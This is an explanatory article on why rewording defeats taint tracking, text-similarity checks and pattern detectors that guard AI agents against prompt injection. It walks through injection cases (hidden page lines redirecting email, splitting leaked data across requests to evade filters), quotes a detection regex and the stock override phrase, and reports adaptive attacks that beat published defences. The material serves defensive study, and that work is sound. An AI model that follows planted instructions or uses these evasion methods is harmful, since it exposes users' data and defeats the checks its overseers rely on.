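# Why rewording defeats taint tracking and pattern detectors, and what such guards are still worth

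## What do taint trackers and pattern detectors check?

Taint tracking is a computer security method that follows untrusted data through a program and stops it before it reaches an operation that could do harm. The tracker marks data as tainted if it came from an untrusted source or was influenced by one. Pattern detection is a cruder method that searches text for wording that attackers are known to use. Engineers built both methods for web servers and telephones, before language models existed, and now apply them to AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model reads text, picks a next step and carries it out through tools such as a browser or a mail client. Unlike most older software, an agent also rewrites what it reads.

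Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague a summary of a supplier's web page. The agent fetches the page, the model writes a five-sentence summary, and the mail tool sends it. Whoever runs the page could have put anything on it.

### Source, sink, label and policy

The web page is a source, a point where untrusted data enters. Sending the email is a sink, an action that could do harm. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) define a source as any tool whose output may contain text that an attacker controls, and a sink as any tool whose use may affect security. So tools that search the web, read mail or retrieve stored notes are sources, and tools that send mail or run code are sinks. The label marks data as coming from a source. It can be a single bit, but Cai and colleagues include the identity and time of the source event and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

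Tainted data can reach a sink without an attack, as it does here, where the user wanted the page's content in that email. Sekar (2009), in *An Efficient Black-box Technique for Defeating Web Application Attacks*, separates whether the attacker controls part of a sensitive operation from whether the programmer meant to allow that much control. Labels are used to detect the control, and a policy, the rule that applies at the sink, defines how much of it is allowed. Sekar's example is SquirrelMail, a web mail program that passed the recipient's name to an encryption program on a command line. The developers meant users to choose the name, but not to add a semicolon and a second command after it, which is how the attack worked. A reasonable policy for the agent might allow tainted text in the body of the email but refuse it in the recipient field. Policies get harder to write when labels spread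 to so much data that the guard blocks or flags ordinary work, a problem called label creep.

### Prompt injection and its two routes

Prompt injection is text that someone places in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker types to the model and indirect when the attacker plants the text in a page or an email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says models are vulnerable because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched page all sit in one context, separated only by textual markers, and the model processes them as a single sequence. On the supplier's page, the injection might be a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells an assistant to copy its email to another address.

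If the model puts that address in the recipient field, content has moved from source to sink, which is called an explicit flow. The planted line could instead be an instruction to send the summary to everyone in the user's address book. Then nothing in the recipient field would come from the page, even though the planted line determined who got the mail. This is called control influence. Untrusted text changes which action the agent takes, but its content doesn't have to appear in the action.

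The distinction goes back to Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which calls control influence "implicit flow". Denning's example is the one-line program `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b starts at a nonzero value, anyone who reads b at the end learns whether a was zero, even when the assignment never runs. Examples of control influence alone are harder to find in agents. Cai and colleagues illustrate it with a poisoned search result that makes an agent call an upload tool instead of the code-running tool its task required, and they say that such attacks leave no trace in the data at the sink. But in their example, the upload address in the tool call is copied from the search result, so a plain text comparison would have caught it.

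### Three ways to decide

A guard can carry a label with the data, compare text at the sink with text from the source, or search for known attack wording.

**Taint propagation** carries the label through every operation. Denning supplied the theory. Every object a has a security class, written here as cl(a). A relation A → B means that information in class A may move into class B, and an operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two others. A program may store a value f(a₁, …, aₙ) in b only if

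cl(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ cl(aₙ) → cl(b).

Denning applied the rule mainly to secrecy, where it keeps confidential data out of non-confidential files. Taint tracking replaces "confidential" with "untrusted", so trusted ⊕ untrusted = untrusted, and untrusted data may not enter a sink that requires trusted data. The condition does not depend on what the function f does. If f is "write a five-sentence summary" and its inputs are the user's request and the supplier's page, the summary is untrusted whichever words the model picks.

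Perl, a scripting language much used for early web programs, has had a practical form of taint tracking since 1989. In taint mode, which according to the documentation exists "to prevent stupid mistakes", the interpreter marks command-line arguments, environment variables and all file input. It halts with a fatal error when a marked value reaches a command that opens a shell or changes files. One tainted value taints the whole expression, but the result stays clean if the value only selects between two fixed strings through the conditional operator. Perl ignores this kind of control influence by design. A programmer can remove a mark by matching the value against a regular expression (a formal description of a set of strings) and keeping the part that matched. The documentation calls this deliberate step "laundering", and the interpreter does not check whether the expression was strict. With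 agents, the word refers to an accident in which text loses its label in a summary, in storage or in a trusted component but keeps its meaning.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) applied the method to phones, modifying Android to follow private data such as location and phone numbers from the sensor or database to the network. It tags private data rather than hostile input, but the mechanism is the same. Each variable carries a 32-bit tag, with one bit for each kind of marking. Copying a value copies its tag, combining two values gives the union of their tags, and assigning a constant clears the tag. Table lookups matter for rewording because a program may convert lower case to upper case by looking up "a" in a table and reading out "A". The "A" in the table is untagged, so TaintDroid also gives the result the tag of the "a" used to look it up.

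TaintDroid's designers then ran 30 popular apps and found 105 transmissions of tainted data, 37 of which they judged clearly legitimate. The tracker had correctly flagged those 37 as private data leaving the phone, but whether the data should leave was a matter for policy. TaintDroid follows only explicit flows, and its designers acknowledge that a malicious app could get data out through control flow.

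**Taint inference**, which Sekar introduced, works without labels. Propagating labels often slowed programs by a factor of two or more, and it required changes to every statement of the program and a separate implementation for each language. Sekar instead recorded a web application's inputs and outputs, and inferred taint wherever part of the output closely resembled an input. This added less than 5 per cent overhead. The method relies on how web applications in particular handle input. They make small changes to a form field and insert it into a database query or a command, and Sekar observed that such changes leave most characters alone. SquirrelMail, for example, split the attacker's recipient list and added a few characters around each name, but the output still plainly resembled the input.

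*A security check with no model in it*, by a developer writing as bamdad, describes a similar but stricter check for agents. It reads the log of a finished run and reports a finding when text that a source returned appears verbatim in the input of a later sink, unless a step in between validates, redacts or asks for approval. Both checks ignore everything that happened between source and sink except what shows in the text. Sekar's should cope better with a light edit, since it tolerates small changes and bamdad's needs the literal string. A full paraphrase, which keeps the meaning but no distinctive run of the original words, leaves either check very little to compare.

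A **pattern detector** flags any text that contains a phrase or matches a regular expression from a fixed list. ModSecurity, the open-source web firewall that Sekar built on, undoes encodings that would disguise the text of incoming requests, then applies filters of this kind. For an agent, the list might contain stock phrases that tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions. The detector doesn't check where a text came from or where it is going. It would flag a security newsletter that quotes one of the phrases, but pass the supplier's page if the attacker had reworded the request. A taint tracker would mark both pages as untrusted, and its policy would determine how they could be used.

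### Repeatable verdicts and error rates

All three methods can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same verdict. bamdad argues for this property. The usual alternative is to ask a language model to judge a run, but a model may score the same run differently on a second attempt or after an update. That is awkward if the verdict decides whether a code change goes into a product. bamdad's check is deterministic because it uses no model, network or randomness.

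But bamdad also concedes that the check misses a value that the agent has transformed so much that it no longer matches literally. Because the check is deterministic, it will miss that value every time. Determinism makes a guard easy to test and audit, but it doesn't make the guard's verdicts correct. It can even help an attacker, who can reuse a text that has passed once and count on it to pass again under the same conditions.

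A guard's accuracy is measured by its recall, the share of real cases it catches, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Cai and colleagues report that NeuroTaint, their tool for auditing agent logs, had a recall of 0.935 on 400 scenarios they built themselves, so it missed about 6.5 per cent of real flows. Neither number means much alone. If ten of 10,000 outgoing emails carry out an injected instruction, a guard with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate catches nine of the ten but also stops about a hundred harmless emails, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, is a different measure, since the model may ignore an injection that the guard let through.

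Recall also depends on who is attacking. A careless attacker pastes in a known text and never checks whether it worked. A mass attacker spreads one text over thousands of pages and tolerates a low success rate. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the guard and revises the text until it passes. For the defender, these attackers differ in work factor, the effort needed to get past the guard relative to the attacker's resources. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks up to October 2025. Sixteen used hand-written templates and 14 searched for effective text automatically, yet defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on templates to measure security. A recall figure from such a test applies to the careless attacker and perhaps to the mass attacker, but not to the adaptive one.

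### What a language model changes

Taint tracking suits ordinary programs because they mostly copy values or compute on them. An analyst can specify once how each operation affects a label, and the text at the sink usually resembles the text at the source. In *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out that program analysis depends on summaries of how each function's outputs relate to its inputs, and that a call to a language model has no such summary. The tool must then either taint everything the model returns, which causes false alarms, or drop the taint and miss real flows.

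Xu and colleagues studied what models do with the values that programs insert into prompts. They took 4,154 Python files from public code, filled in plausible values, ran the prompts and sorted 9,083 pairs of inserted value and output into five levels, by how much of the value the output preserved. At the highest level, the output repeats the value's words. At the second, it keeps the meaning in other words, as when "fix the login bug" becomes a request to resolve an authentication issue. At the third, it summarizes the main points. At the fourth, it gives only a signal, such as a score of 4 for a product review, and at the lowest it contains no trace of the value.

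The agent reading the supplier's page could use it at any of these levels. It might quote a price, rephrase a paragraph or condense the page. It might also reduce the page to a yes or no that decides whether the email goes out, and then the attacker would need to control only one bit. Text comparison is suited to the top level. Denning's rule holds at every level, but it would also taint an output that the page did not affect.

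Cai and colleagues describe a case close to the running example. An agent researches a topic, summarises the pages it finds and writes a memo. One page contains a hidden request to include a confidential patient note, rewritten in an analyst's style and not quoted. The memo gives the diagnosis and the drug but contains no exact string from the planted text, so a matcher finds nothing. FIDES, a system that uses source and sink labels, flags the run because a tool that reads web pages fed a tool that writes reports. The same rule would also flag every legitimate research task the agent does.

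## Why does a full paraphrase break taint tracking that matches text?

Taint inference compares text at the sink with text from the source, so it works only if some of the source's wording reaches the sink. Suppose the supplier's page contains the sentence "send a copy of every invoice to the archive team before payment", and the agent later drafts an emailed instruction to the accounts department. The guard has to compare the draft with its record of the page to determine whether the page influenced the email.

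The model might write any of three emails. The first lightly edits the page's text, changing "every" to "each". The second fully paraphrases it as "records staff should get duplicates of all bills ahead of settlement". The third takes nothing from the page, because the user asked the agent to tell an assistant to "send a copy of the agenda to the whole team before Friday". A useful matching method would score the first two emails above the third, which is harmless.

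### Runs, triples and subsequences

The simplest method is an exact substring search, which checks whether the email contains a stretch of the source text, character for character. No email will contain the whole page, so the guard needs a minimum match length, say five words in a row. It catches the light edit, which keeps the seven words from "invoice" to "payment" intact. It correctly allows the harmless email, which shares a run of only four words with the page, "send a copy of". But it misses the paraphrase, whose longest shared run is the single word "of", and lowering the minimum to one word would flag nearly every email in English.

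Counting word triples is more tolerant, because the match doesn't have to be one unbroken run. A text of n words has n − 2 overlapping triples, so the twelve-word source has ten: "send a copy", "a copy of", "copy of every" and so on. The Jaccard score is the number of triples that both texts contain, divided by the number of distinct triples in the two texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

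Changing "every" to "each" alters the three triples that contained the word and leaves the other seven unchanged. Together the two texts then have 10 + 10 − 7 = 13 distinct triples, for a score of 7/13, or 0.54. The paraphrase shares no triples with the source and scores 0. The harmless email shares two of 18 distinct triples, "send a copy" and "a copy of", and scores 0.11.

The guard flags any email whose score reaches a threshold. Any threshold above 0 misses the paraphrase, and a threshold of 0 flags everything, including the harmless email. Smaller units make the problem worse. With single words instead of triples, the paraphrase's score rises to 0.05 because of the shared word "of", but the harmless email's score rises to 0.53.

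Jaccard scores also drop when the texts differ in length. If the agent copied the source sentence word for word from a 2,000-word page, the sentence and the page would share ten triples out of about 2,000 and score 0.005. A guard for agents therefore has to split the page into sentences first, or divide the number of shared triples by the number in the shorter text.

Cai and colleagues divide by the shorter text in NeuroTaint. They use the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of elements that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed:

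ratio = |LCS(source, sink)| / min(|source|, |sink|).

Counted in words, the light edit keeps 11 of 12, the paraphrase 1 of 11 and the harmless email 8 of 12.

| Measure | "each" for "every" | Full paraphrase | Harmless email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run, in words | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Jaccard score, word triples | 0.54 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Jaccard score, single words | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| LCS ratio, in words | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

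The harmless email matches the original more closely than the paraphrase does on every measure. These are constructed sentences, so the numbers don't measure how often this happens, but the cause is general. Unrelated business emails share stock phrases, and a full paraphrase by definition keeps none of the original's distinctive phrases.

Cai and colleagues set their threshold low, at 0.15, because the text in a tool call tends to be short. Applied to words, that threshold flags the harmless email and misses the paraphrase. Applied to characters, it would flag almost everything, since a page of a few thousand characters contains the letters of nearly any short sentence in the right order if gaps of any length are allowed. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the method breaks when a model rewrites the text completely, and NeuroTaint compares meanings in such cases. In their benchmark, exact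 or string evidence was the main evidence for 60 of the 200 real flows.

### A marker planted in the source

A guard can avoid judging similarity by planting a marker in the text that could not appear by chance. NeuroTaint generates a random identifier for each source, appends it to the content the tool returns, and checks later tool calls for it. If the identifier turns up, the model almost certainly copied from that source. Cai and colleagues report no false alarms from this check.

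A missing marker is very weak evidence that the output doesn't draw on the document, because paraphrasing the invoice sentence doesn't require the model to copy a meaningless code from the end of the page. Cai and colleagues write that an appended marker survives most summarising that cuts off the end of a long document. This is puzzling, because cutting off the end should remove the marker.

The idea of marking inputs is older than agents. As Sekar recounts, Zhendong Su and Gary Wassermann put bracketing characters around each input to a web application and expected the brackets to stay in place until the database query, where the guard could remove them. Sekar objected that this would break real programs. SquirrelMail and phpBB, a forum program, had inputs that never went into a database query, so the brackets would not have been removed. Applications also used inputs to build file names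 and links, or made assumptions about their length. An agent handles stray characters better than a web application does, but the marker may still appear in an email to a customer.

### Sekar's approximate matching

Sekar designed taint inference to cope with light edits. The method uses edit distance, the lowest total cost of the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. For an input s and an output t, the taint distance is

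TD(s, t) = min ED(s, u) / D(s), taken over all substrings u of t,

where ED is the edit distance and D(s) is the cost of deleting the whole of s. An exact copy anywhere in the output gives 0, and an empty output gives 1. The guard infers taint when the distance is at most a threshold d.

The algorithm finds the minimum by filling in a table. The entry in row i and column j is the smallest edit distance between the first i characters of the input and any stretch of the output that ends at character j. Starting a match partway through the output adds nothing to the distance, but skipping a character of the input does, so the method can find a short form field inside a long query. Filling in the full table takes too long for large outputs, so Sekar first slides a window along the output, compares its character counts with the input's, and does the full calculation only where the counts are close.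 Sekar proved that this filter never discards a true match, and measured an average speed-up of about 14 times for taint inference.

If every edit counts as 1, SquirrelMail's few edits to the attacker's 29-character input give a distance below 0.2. Changing "every" to "each" in the invoice sentence takes four edits on 63 characters, a distance of 0.06. Sekar never set d higher than 0.3, so an email would have to keep at least 45 of the 63 characters in order to stay within the limit. The harmless email keeps slightly fewer than 45, so here the method does separate the light edit from the unrelated text, but the paraphrase also falls outside the limit, by a wide margin.

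For a real page, the guard would have to cut the text into pieces, as with the Jaccard score, because every character of the input that is missing from the output adds to the distance. Otherwise, a sentence copied exactly from a page a hundred times its length would have a distance of 0.99.

Sekar chose the thresholds by generating random strings and counting how often they matched by accident. For an input and an output of eight characters each, a threshold of 0.33 gave about one accidental match in ten million, and the rate grew with the length of the output. Very short inputs had to match exactly. Random strings represent passwords and form fields reasonably well, but they represent English prose poorly because people often reuse the same phrases.

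Sekar's method did very well in tests, but the largest test used a public collection of attacks that was older than the method, so the collection's creators could not have adapted any attack to it. The attacks targeted five Java applications, and some were written to evade detection. The applications themselves caught 15,337 of the 36,753 attacks. The other 21,416 led to a malicious database query, and the guard blocked all of them: 21,106 because it recognised an injection, and 310 because its parser could not read the query. It raised no alarm on about 3,800 legitimate requests, many of which the creators had made to look like attacks.

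The results also depend on the application passing on its input largely unchanged, and Sekar advised against using the method for applications that transform their inputs extensively.

Sekar's guard also parsed the outgoing query or command and blocked tainted text only if it changed the structure, as the second command did in the SquirrelMail attack. Accidental matches in harmless input therefore rarely caused an alarm. An email that an agent writes in English has no such structure to check, and "Please pay by Friday" is the same sentence whether it came from the user or from the supplier's page.

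### Attacks on taint inference

Later work challenged the assumption that input arrives nearly intact. In *Taintless*, a Black Hat security conference presentation, Naderi, Bagheri and Ramezany judged that Sekar's method worked well against trivial attacks but would fail against encoded or transformed input. In *Joza*, Naderi-Afooshteh, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) developed new attacks that exploited weaknesses in taint inference, then built a defence that combined two opposite kinds of taint inference.

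Sekar's method, negative inference, looks for untrusted input in the outgoing query. Positive inference looks for the program's own fixed strings in the query and treats the rest as untrusted. Transforming the input doesn't help against positive inference, which never looks at the input. The attacker would have to assemble the attack from strings that the program already contains, and Naderi-Afooshteh and colleagues wrote a tool that searches for such strings. Joza combines the two methods, so an attack must get past both checks at once. Naderi-Afooshteh and colleagues report that it stopped real database attacks with no false alarms and an overhead of 4 per cent.

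Positive inference only partly works for agents. The trusted strings would be the user's request and the developer's instructions, but a model writing a summary uses mostly words that appear in neither, so the guard would flag the body of nearly every email. It would probably work better on the recipient field, because in an honest task the address usually comes from the user's request or address book.

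An agent is also more likely than a web application to transform text. A web application changes text only in the ways its programmer coded, so an attacker has to find a change that happens to hide the attack. A language model rewords text as part of its normal work, so taint inference can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. An attacker can also request the rewording in planted text, as in the patient note case from Cai and colleagues.

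### Values that must arrive exact

Some parts of an attack, such as email addresses, account numbers, URLs and access keys, cannot be reworded. "The archive team" can become "records staff" because a reader understands both, but a mail server delivers only to the exact address it receives. If an attack depends on a value that only the attacker's text supplied, that value has to reach the sink intact.

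In an example from Cai and colleagues, a planted instruction tells the agent to forward all emails to a certain address, and the model rewrites it as advice to copy in an archiving service at the same address. They use the example to show why a guard must compare meanings, since too little of the wording survives to trigger their string check. Counted in words, the LCS ratio is 1/7, or 0.14, just under their threshold of 0.15. But the one shared word is the attacker's address, so a guard that extracted addresses and compared them separately would have found it without judging meaning.

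Such a guard would pick out the fixed-format strings in a tool call, remove trivial differences such as spaces in an account number, and search for each string in the user's request and in everything the agent has read. A recipient that appears on the supplier's page but not in the request deserves attention. Accidental matches are rare because these values are long and specific. Two unrelated emails may both contain "send a copy of", but they are very unlikely to contain the same 22-character German bank account number.

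The guard can also apply a different rule to each field, like the policy that allows tainted text in the body of an email but not in the recipient field. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) extends this to other tools, so that a retrieved document may inform a report but not a shell command. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, explains that a legitimate tool becomes unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted text, so permission to use the tool is not enough.

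*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that relies partly on exact values. The agent reports where each argument of a tool call came from, and the guard checks the report against the record. If the agent attributes a recipient to the user's request, but the same string appears in an email the agent has read, the guard detects the conflict. The guard also keeps a list of recipients, account numbers, file names and similar values from earlier harmless runs, but leaves out message bodies and URLs because they change with every call. A classifier examines the pattern of origins, and a language model judges the calls that remain undecided.

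Sequeira and colleagues tested whether wording mattered by running attacks in three phrasings. The guard blocked between 90.8 and 92.3 per cent of the attacks in each phrasing, as one would expect if its verdict depends on where the values came from. The evidence is limited, though. Two of the phrasings had only 78 and 65 successful attacks to test on, and all three were fixed templates that nobody revised to get past the guard. The figures are also for the whole system, so they don't show what exact matching achieves alone.

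### Where exact matching stops

An exact match shows where a value came from, but not whether the agent should use it. A user may ask the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it. The account number then comes from untrusted text, just as it would in an attack. Sequeira and colleagues found many such requests in two standard benchmarks. They give this as one reason why their guard, trained on their own data, let through only 64.4 per cent of harmless runs on those benchmarks. A version with simple rules in place of the trained classifier let through 79.1 per cent. They also concede that the guard cannot reliably stop a forged invoice that differs from a real one only in the account number.

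The attacker may not need to supply a value at all. In one of Sequeira and colleagues' test cases, the attack makes the agent email a coworker whose address is a normal recipient in other tasks. Their guard blocks the email because the address came from retrieved text and the user had not asked to email anyone. Had the user mentioned the coworker's address for some other purpose, an exact match would have pointed to a trusted origin. Short or common values cause the opposite problem, because an amount of 100 or a date next week appears in so many texts that a match doesn't show where the value came from.

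Encoding also limits text matching. The value has to be exact when it reaches the mail server or the bank, but not when it enters the agent. If the page contains it in another form and the model converts it, the string at the sink appears nowhere in the source. A guard can undo the encodings it knows, as ModSecurity does for web requests, but a language model can follow a description of a conversion that no one has listed.

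An agent can also leak data in pieces. Many companies run leak filters, which search outgoing traffic for secrets such as access keys. A filter that looks for a whole key in one request won't find it if the agent sends a quarter of the key in each of four requests. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested this on an agent asked to summarise a web page. Instructions hidden in the page's title or description told the agent to send private data from its context to an outside server. Over 480 runs, the attack succeeded about 89 per cent of the time, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95 per cent of the successes because the summary looked normal. Splitting the data over several requests cut the amount in any one request by 73 per cent and got it past simple leak filters.

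The success rate is weak evidence about stronger agents, because Lan and colleagues used one small model, qwen2.5:7b, gave it minimal instructions and put the private data directly in its context. But the filter's weakness doesn't depend on the model. A filter could add up fragments across requests, but it would then have to search for much shorter strings, which match by accident far more often.

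The destination is harder to hide. Each fragment has to go to a server the attacker can read, so every request needs a working address. Lan and colleagues found that restricting the agent to a list of approved domains, and checking where redirects led, worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. Data can still leak through an approved domain if outsiders can read what the agent posts there, as on a public forum or a file-sharing site.

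## Why do new phrasings get past pattern detectors?

A pattern detector searches the page itself, whereas taint inference needs the agent's output. The detector can therefore stop an injection before the model sees it, but only if the attacker's wording matches a pattern already on its list.

### Cleaning, matching and the verdict

Detectors usually clean the text before they search it, because an extra space or an odd-looking letter could otherwise hide a phrase on their list. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes this step for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. The step replaces unusual Unicode characters with ordinary ones, collapses runs of spaces, and decodes passages in Base64 or URL encoding, two standard ways of writing text as other characters.

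agent-guards, an open-source package that scans what agents read, also looks for the hiding tricks themselves. These include characters with no width, which split a word for a program but not for a human reader, and text that a page's styling makes invisible. A check like this might catch the invisible line on the supplier's page even if the attacker had reworded it. But honest pages hide text too, for example for blind visitors who use screen readers, and the developers of ctxsentry, a similar scanner, had to make sure that such text didn't set it off.

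Cleaning undoes changes in how words are written, but a synonym passes through it unchanged. Everything then depends on the rules. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) prints a complete list of ten, including this one:

`ignore\s+(previous|all|prior)\s+(instructions?|labels?|classifications?)`

Here `\s+` stands for any amount of space, the bars separate alternatives, and each question mark makes the "s" before it optional. This one rule covers 3 × 6 = 18 phrases, in capitals or lower case. But it allows only one word between "ignore" and the noun, so as written it misses "ignore all previous instructions", probably the best-known attack phrase.

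A detector has to turn a match into a verdict. Depending on the confidence of the match, the chatbot framework can let the text through with a warning, replace the matching passage with a placeholder, or block the whole input. In ai-tool-guard's *injection detection*, each kind of pattern has a weight, up to 0.9 for commands to override instructions and up to 0.6 for requests to play a role. Users who don't want to block anything yet can just log the score. agent-guards attaches the version number of its rules to every verdict so anyone can reproduce it later.

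### Ten places, five alternatives each

Pattern detectors miss new phrasings because an instruction can be worded in many ways, while a rule list is finite and contains only phrases that somebody has already seen or thought of. If an instruction has ten places where the writer can choose among five expressions, it has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions, even without reordering the sentence. The attacker needs only one version that the list doesn't cover and the model still follows. Finding one is often easy, because many lists are open source, and an attacker can probe a secret list by watching what it blocks.

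The defender's problem is smaller than the 9.8 million figure suggests, though, because nobody lists whole sentences. A rule with all five alternatives at all ten places would contain only 50 expressions and match every version. Real rules tend to check only one or two places. If a rule checks the verb and its object, and lists three of the five alternatives for each, it matches 9/25 of the versions, or about 3.5 million, and misses the other 6.25 million.

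Many of those would fail because the model would ignore them. If only one in 10,000 worked, the attacker would still have 625 to choose from. An attacker can also rewrite the request as a note, a condition or a company policy, which removes the places that the rule checks. A determined attacker can therefore probably find a gap, but this argument doesn't show how many attacks a list will miss in practice.

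Defenders can write broader rules, but these match more harmless text. The list of ten also flags any form of "reclassify" and the phrase "no action required", which a supplier might use in a routine maintenance notice. The ctxsentry developers got 733 findings when they ran their scanner on a working code repository of 3,300 files, and careful tuning cut these to five without losing any detections on their benchmark. They still warn that a new paraphrase with no known markers can go undetected.

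Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tried to cover synonyms systematically in prompt-shield, an open-source detector. The program lines up each text with 187 known attack phrases, using a method biologists use to find related stretches of protein or DNA. An identical word adds three points, a word from the same group of synonyms adds two, and an unrelated or inserted word subtracts one. Suppose the program divides the total by the score of an exact copy. A four-word phrase with every word swapped for a listed synonym then scores 8/12, or 0.67, above the threshold of 0.6. If one of the four replacements is not a listed synonym, the score is at most 0.5 and the detector misses the phrase.

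On a public test set of mostly paraphrased attacks, this raised detections from one to 14 out of 60. It also added ten false alarms on 339 harmless texts that contained words typical of attacks. Munirathinam then tested the method against an attacker who knew the synonym groups, and detections fell from 19 out of 20 to none.

### How much do lists catch?

The one detection in 60 came from prompt-shield's ordinary patterns. The same patterns caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in another public set, where most attackers used direct commands to override instructions. The two sets also differ in other ways, but three more benchmarks, with 8,276 attacks in total, gave a similar result. The patterns caught about 92 per cent of explicit overrides and 35 to 45 per cent of subtler injections that lacked the usual keywords. Munirathinam was testing their own tool, so the low figures are more convincing than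 the high ones.

Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, also found low recall. A set of 75 handwritten patterns caught 14.1 per cent of attacks, with a precision of 99.2 per cent, meaning that almost every text they flagged was an attack. The precision figure can't come from the test set Corll describes. That set has 248 attacks, of which the patterns would have caught 35, so precision would have been 100 per cent with no false alarms and 97 per cent with one. Still, other tests also find few false alarms and many misses.

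One of these tests used legal contracts, which companies increasingly give to language models for review. The other party writes the contract and may want to influence the reviewer. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) wrote five patterns from the public vocabulary of prompt injection before they scored any contracts. The patterns raised only two false alarms on 1,193 real contracts, but they caught 22.2 per cent of the attacks, or two of nine templates. These were presumably the two that open with the stock override phrase. The same request written as a contract clause contains none of the vocabulary that the patterns match.

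"Novel phrasing gets through," the agent-guards developers write, adding that anyone who reads the rules can write around them. CloneGuard, a scanner for coding agents, combines patterns with a trained classifier. Its *Limitations* page reports that when Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote attacks designed to evade both, 16.7 per cent got through. The developers don't give the number of attempts, so the figure could come from one success in six. It also doesn't show how well the patterns would have done alone. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the protection depends partly on how much effort or money each attempt takes.

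### Do trained classifiers depend on wording too?

A classifier is a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, and can in principle recognise phrasings that nobody listed. Heimann and colleagues tested eleven classifiers sold or published as prompt injection guards. None had both higher recall and fewer false alarms than the five patterns. Two flagged all 510 contracts in a public collection, none of which contained an attack. Another flagged no harmless contracts but could hardly tell a contract with an injection from the same contract without one.

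To find out what the classifiers responded to, Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences from every combination of six requests (five harmful, one harmless), two forms of address, two verbs, three openings and seven topics. Adding the stock override phrase at the start raised the average score of one version of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier, from 0.04 to 0.94. The request itself mattered much less. Only one classifier flagged the harmful requests much more often than the harmless one, by 28 percentage points, and several flagged the harmless one more often. More than half of the classifiers gave lower scores to instructions addressed to an AI system, although finding such instructions in a contract is a warning sign.

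They also had a different language model write new attacks without seeing the originals. Most classifiers detected these about as well as the originals, but detection dropped sharply for two, PIGuard and the first version of Protect AI's detector. Those two, at least, had relied on particular phrases to detect the earlier attacks. Surrounding text also affected detection. Protect AI's first version flagged three of four openly worded attacks when they were tested alone, but only 2 per cent of the contracts that contained them.

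Contracts are a hard test because they are full of legitimate commands, but the problem also occurs with other texts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, found that changes of format, such as wrapping a text as a data record, mainly caused false alarms on harmless text. It attributes these false alarms to surface features that the detectors had learned in training.

Large language models did much better as judges in the contract test. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms on either collection and scored every contract with an injection higher than its clean version. A cheaper setup, in which the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read everything and Opus checked what it flagged, caught 90 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms. But nobody revised the attacks to get past these judges. Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that Unit 42, a security research group,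 had manipulated AI judges into approving forbidden content 99 per cent of the time, and that the group said retraining could bring that rate close to zero.

### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test with adaptive attackers, covers twelve published defences. Some were built against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user rather than a third party tries to misuse the model. Three defences change the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO), for example by marking off parts of the text or repeating the user's request after untrusted text. Another three train the model on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign), and four are separate detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor).

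The remaining two use a hidden test. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word while reading the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the instruction to make them probably came from the untrusted text.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, all of which propose a text, score the result and revise the text:

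- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal values to work out which words to change. Nasr and colleagues used this kind only against RPO, and generally recommend the others as more reliable.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target.
- **Search** uses a language model to rewrite the most promising texts so far, with up to 800 queries to the target.
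- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and 20,000 dollars in prizes.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defences, but these attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of them. The rate rose from about 1 per cent to over 95 per cent for Spotlighting, and from 2 to 96 per cent for MetaSecAlign. Circuit Breakers failed every time. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95 per cent with it.

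Of the twelve, the detectors most resemble pattern lists. The table gives their results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Detector | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
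| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and did best against the search, but the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard hardly interfered with the agent's work but stopped almost no attacks. The results also depend on the model. With GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the fixed attack never worked, but the search succeeded 75 per cent of the time. PIGuard reduced that to 49 per cent.

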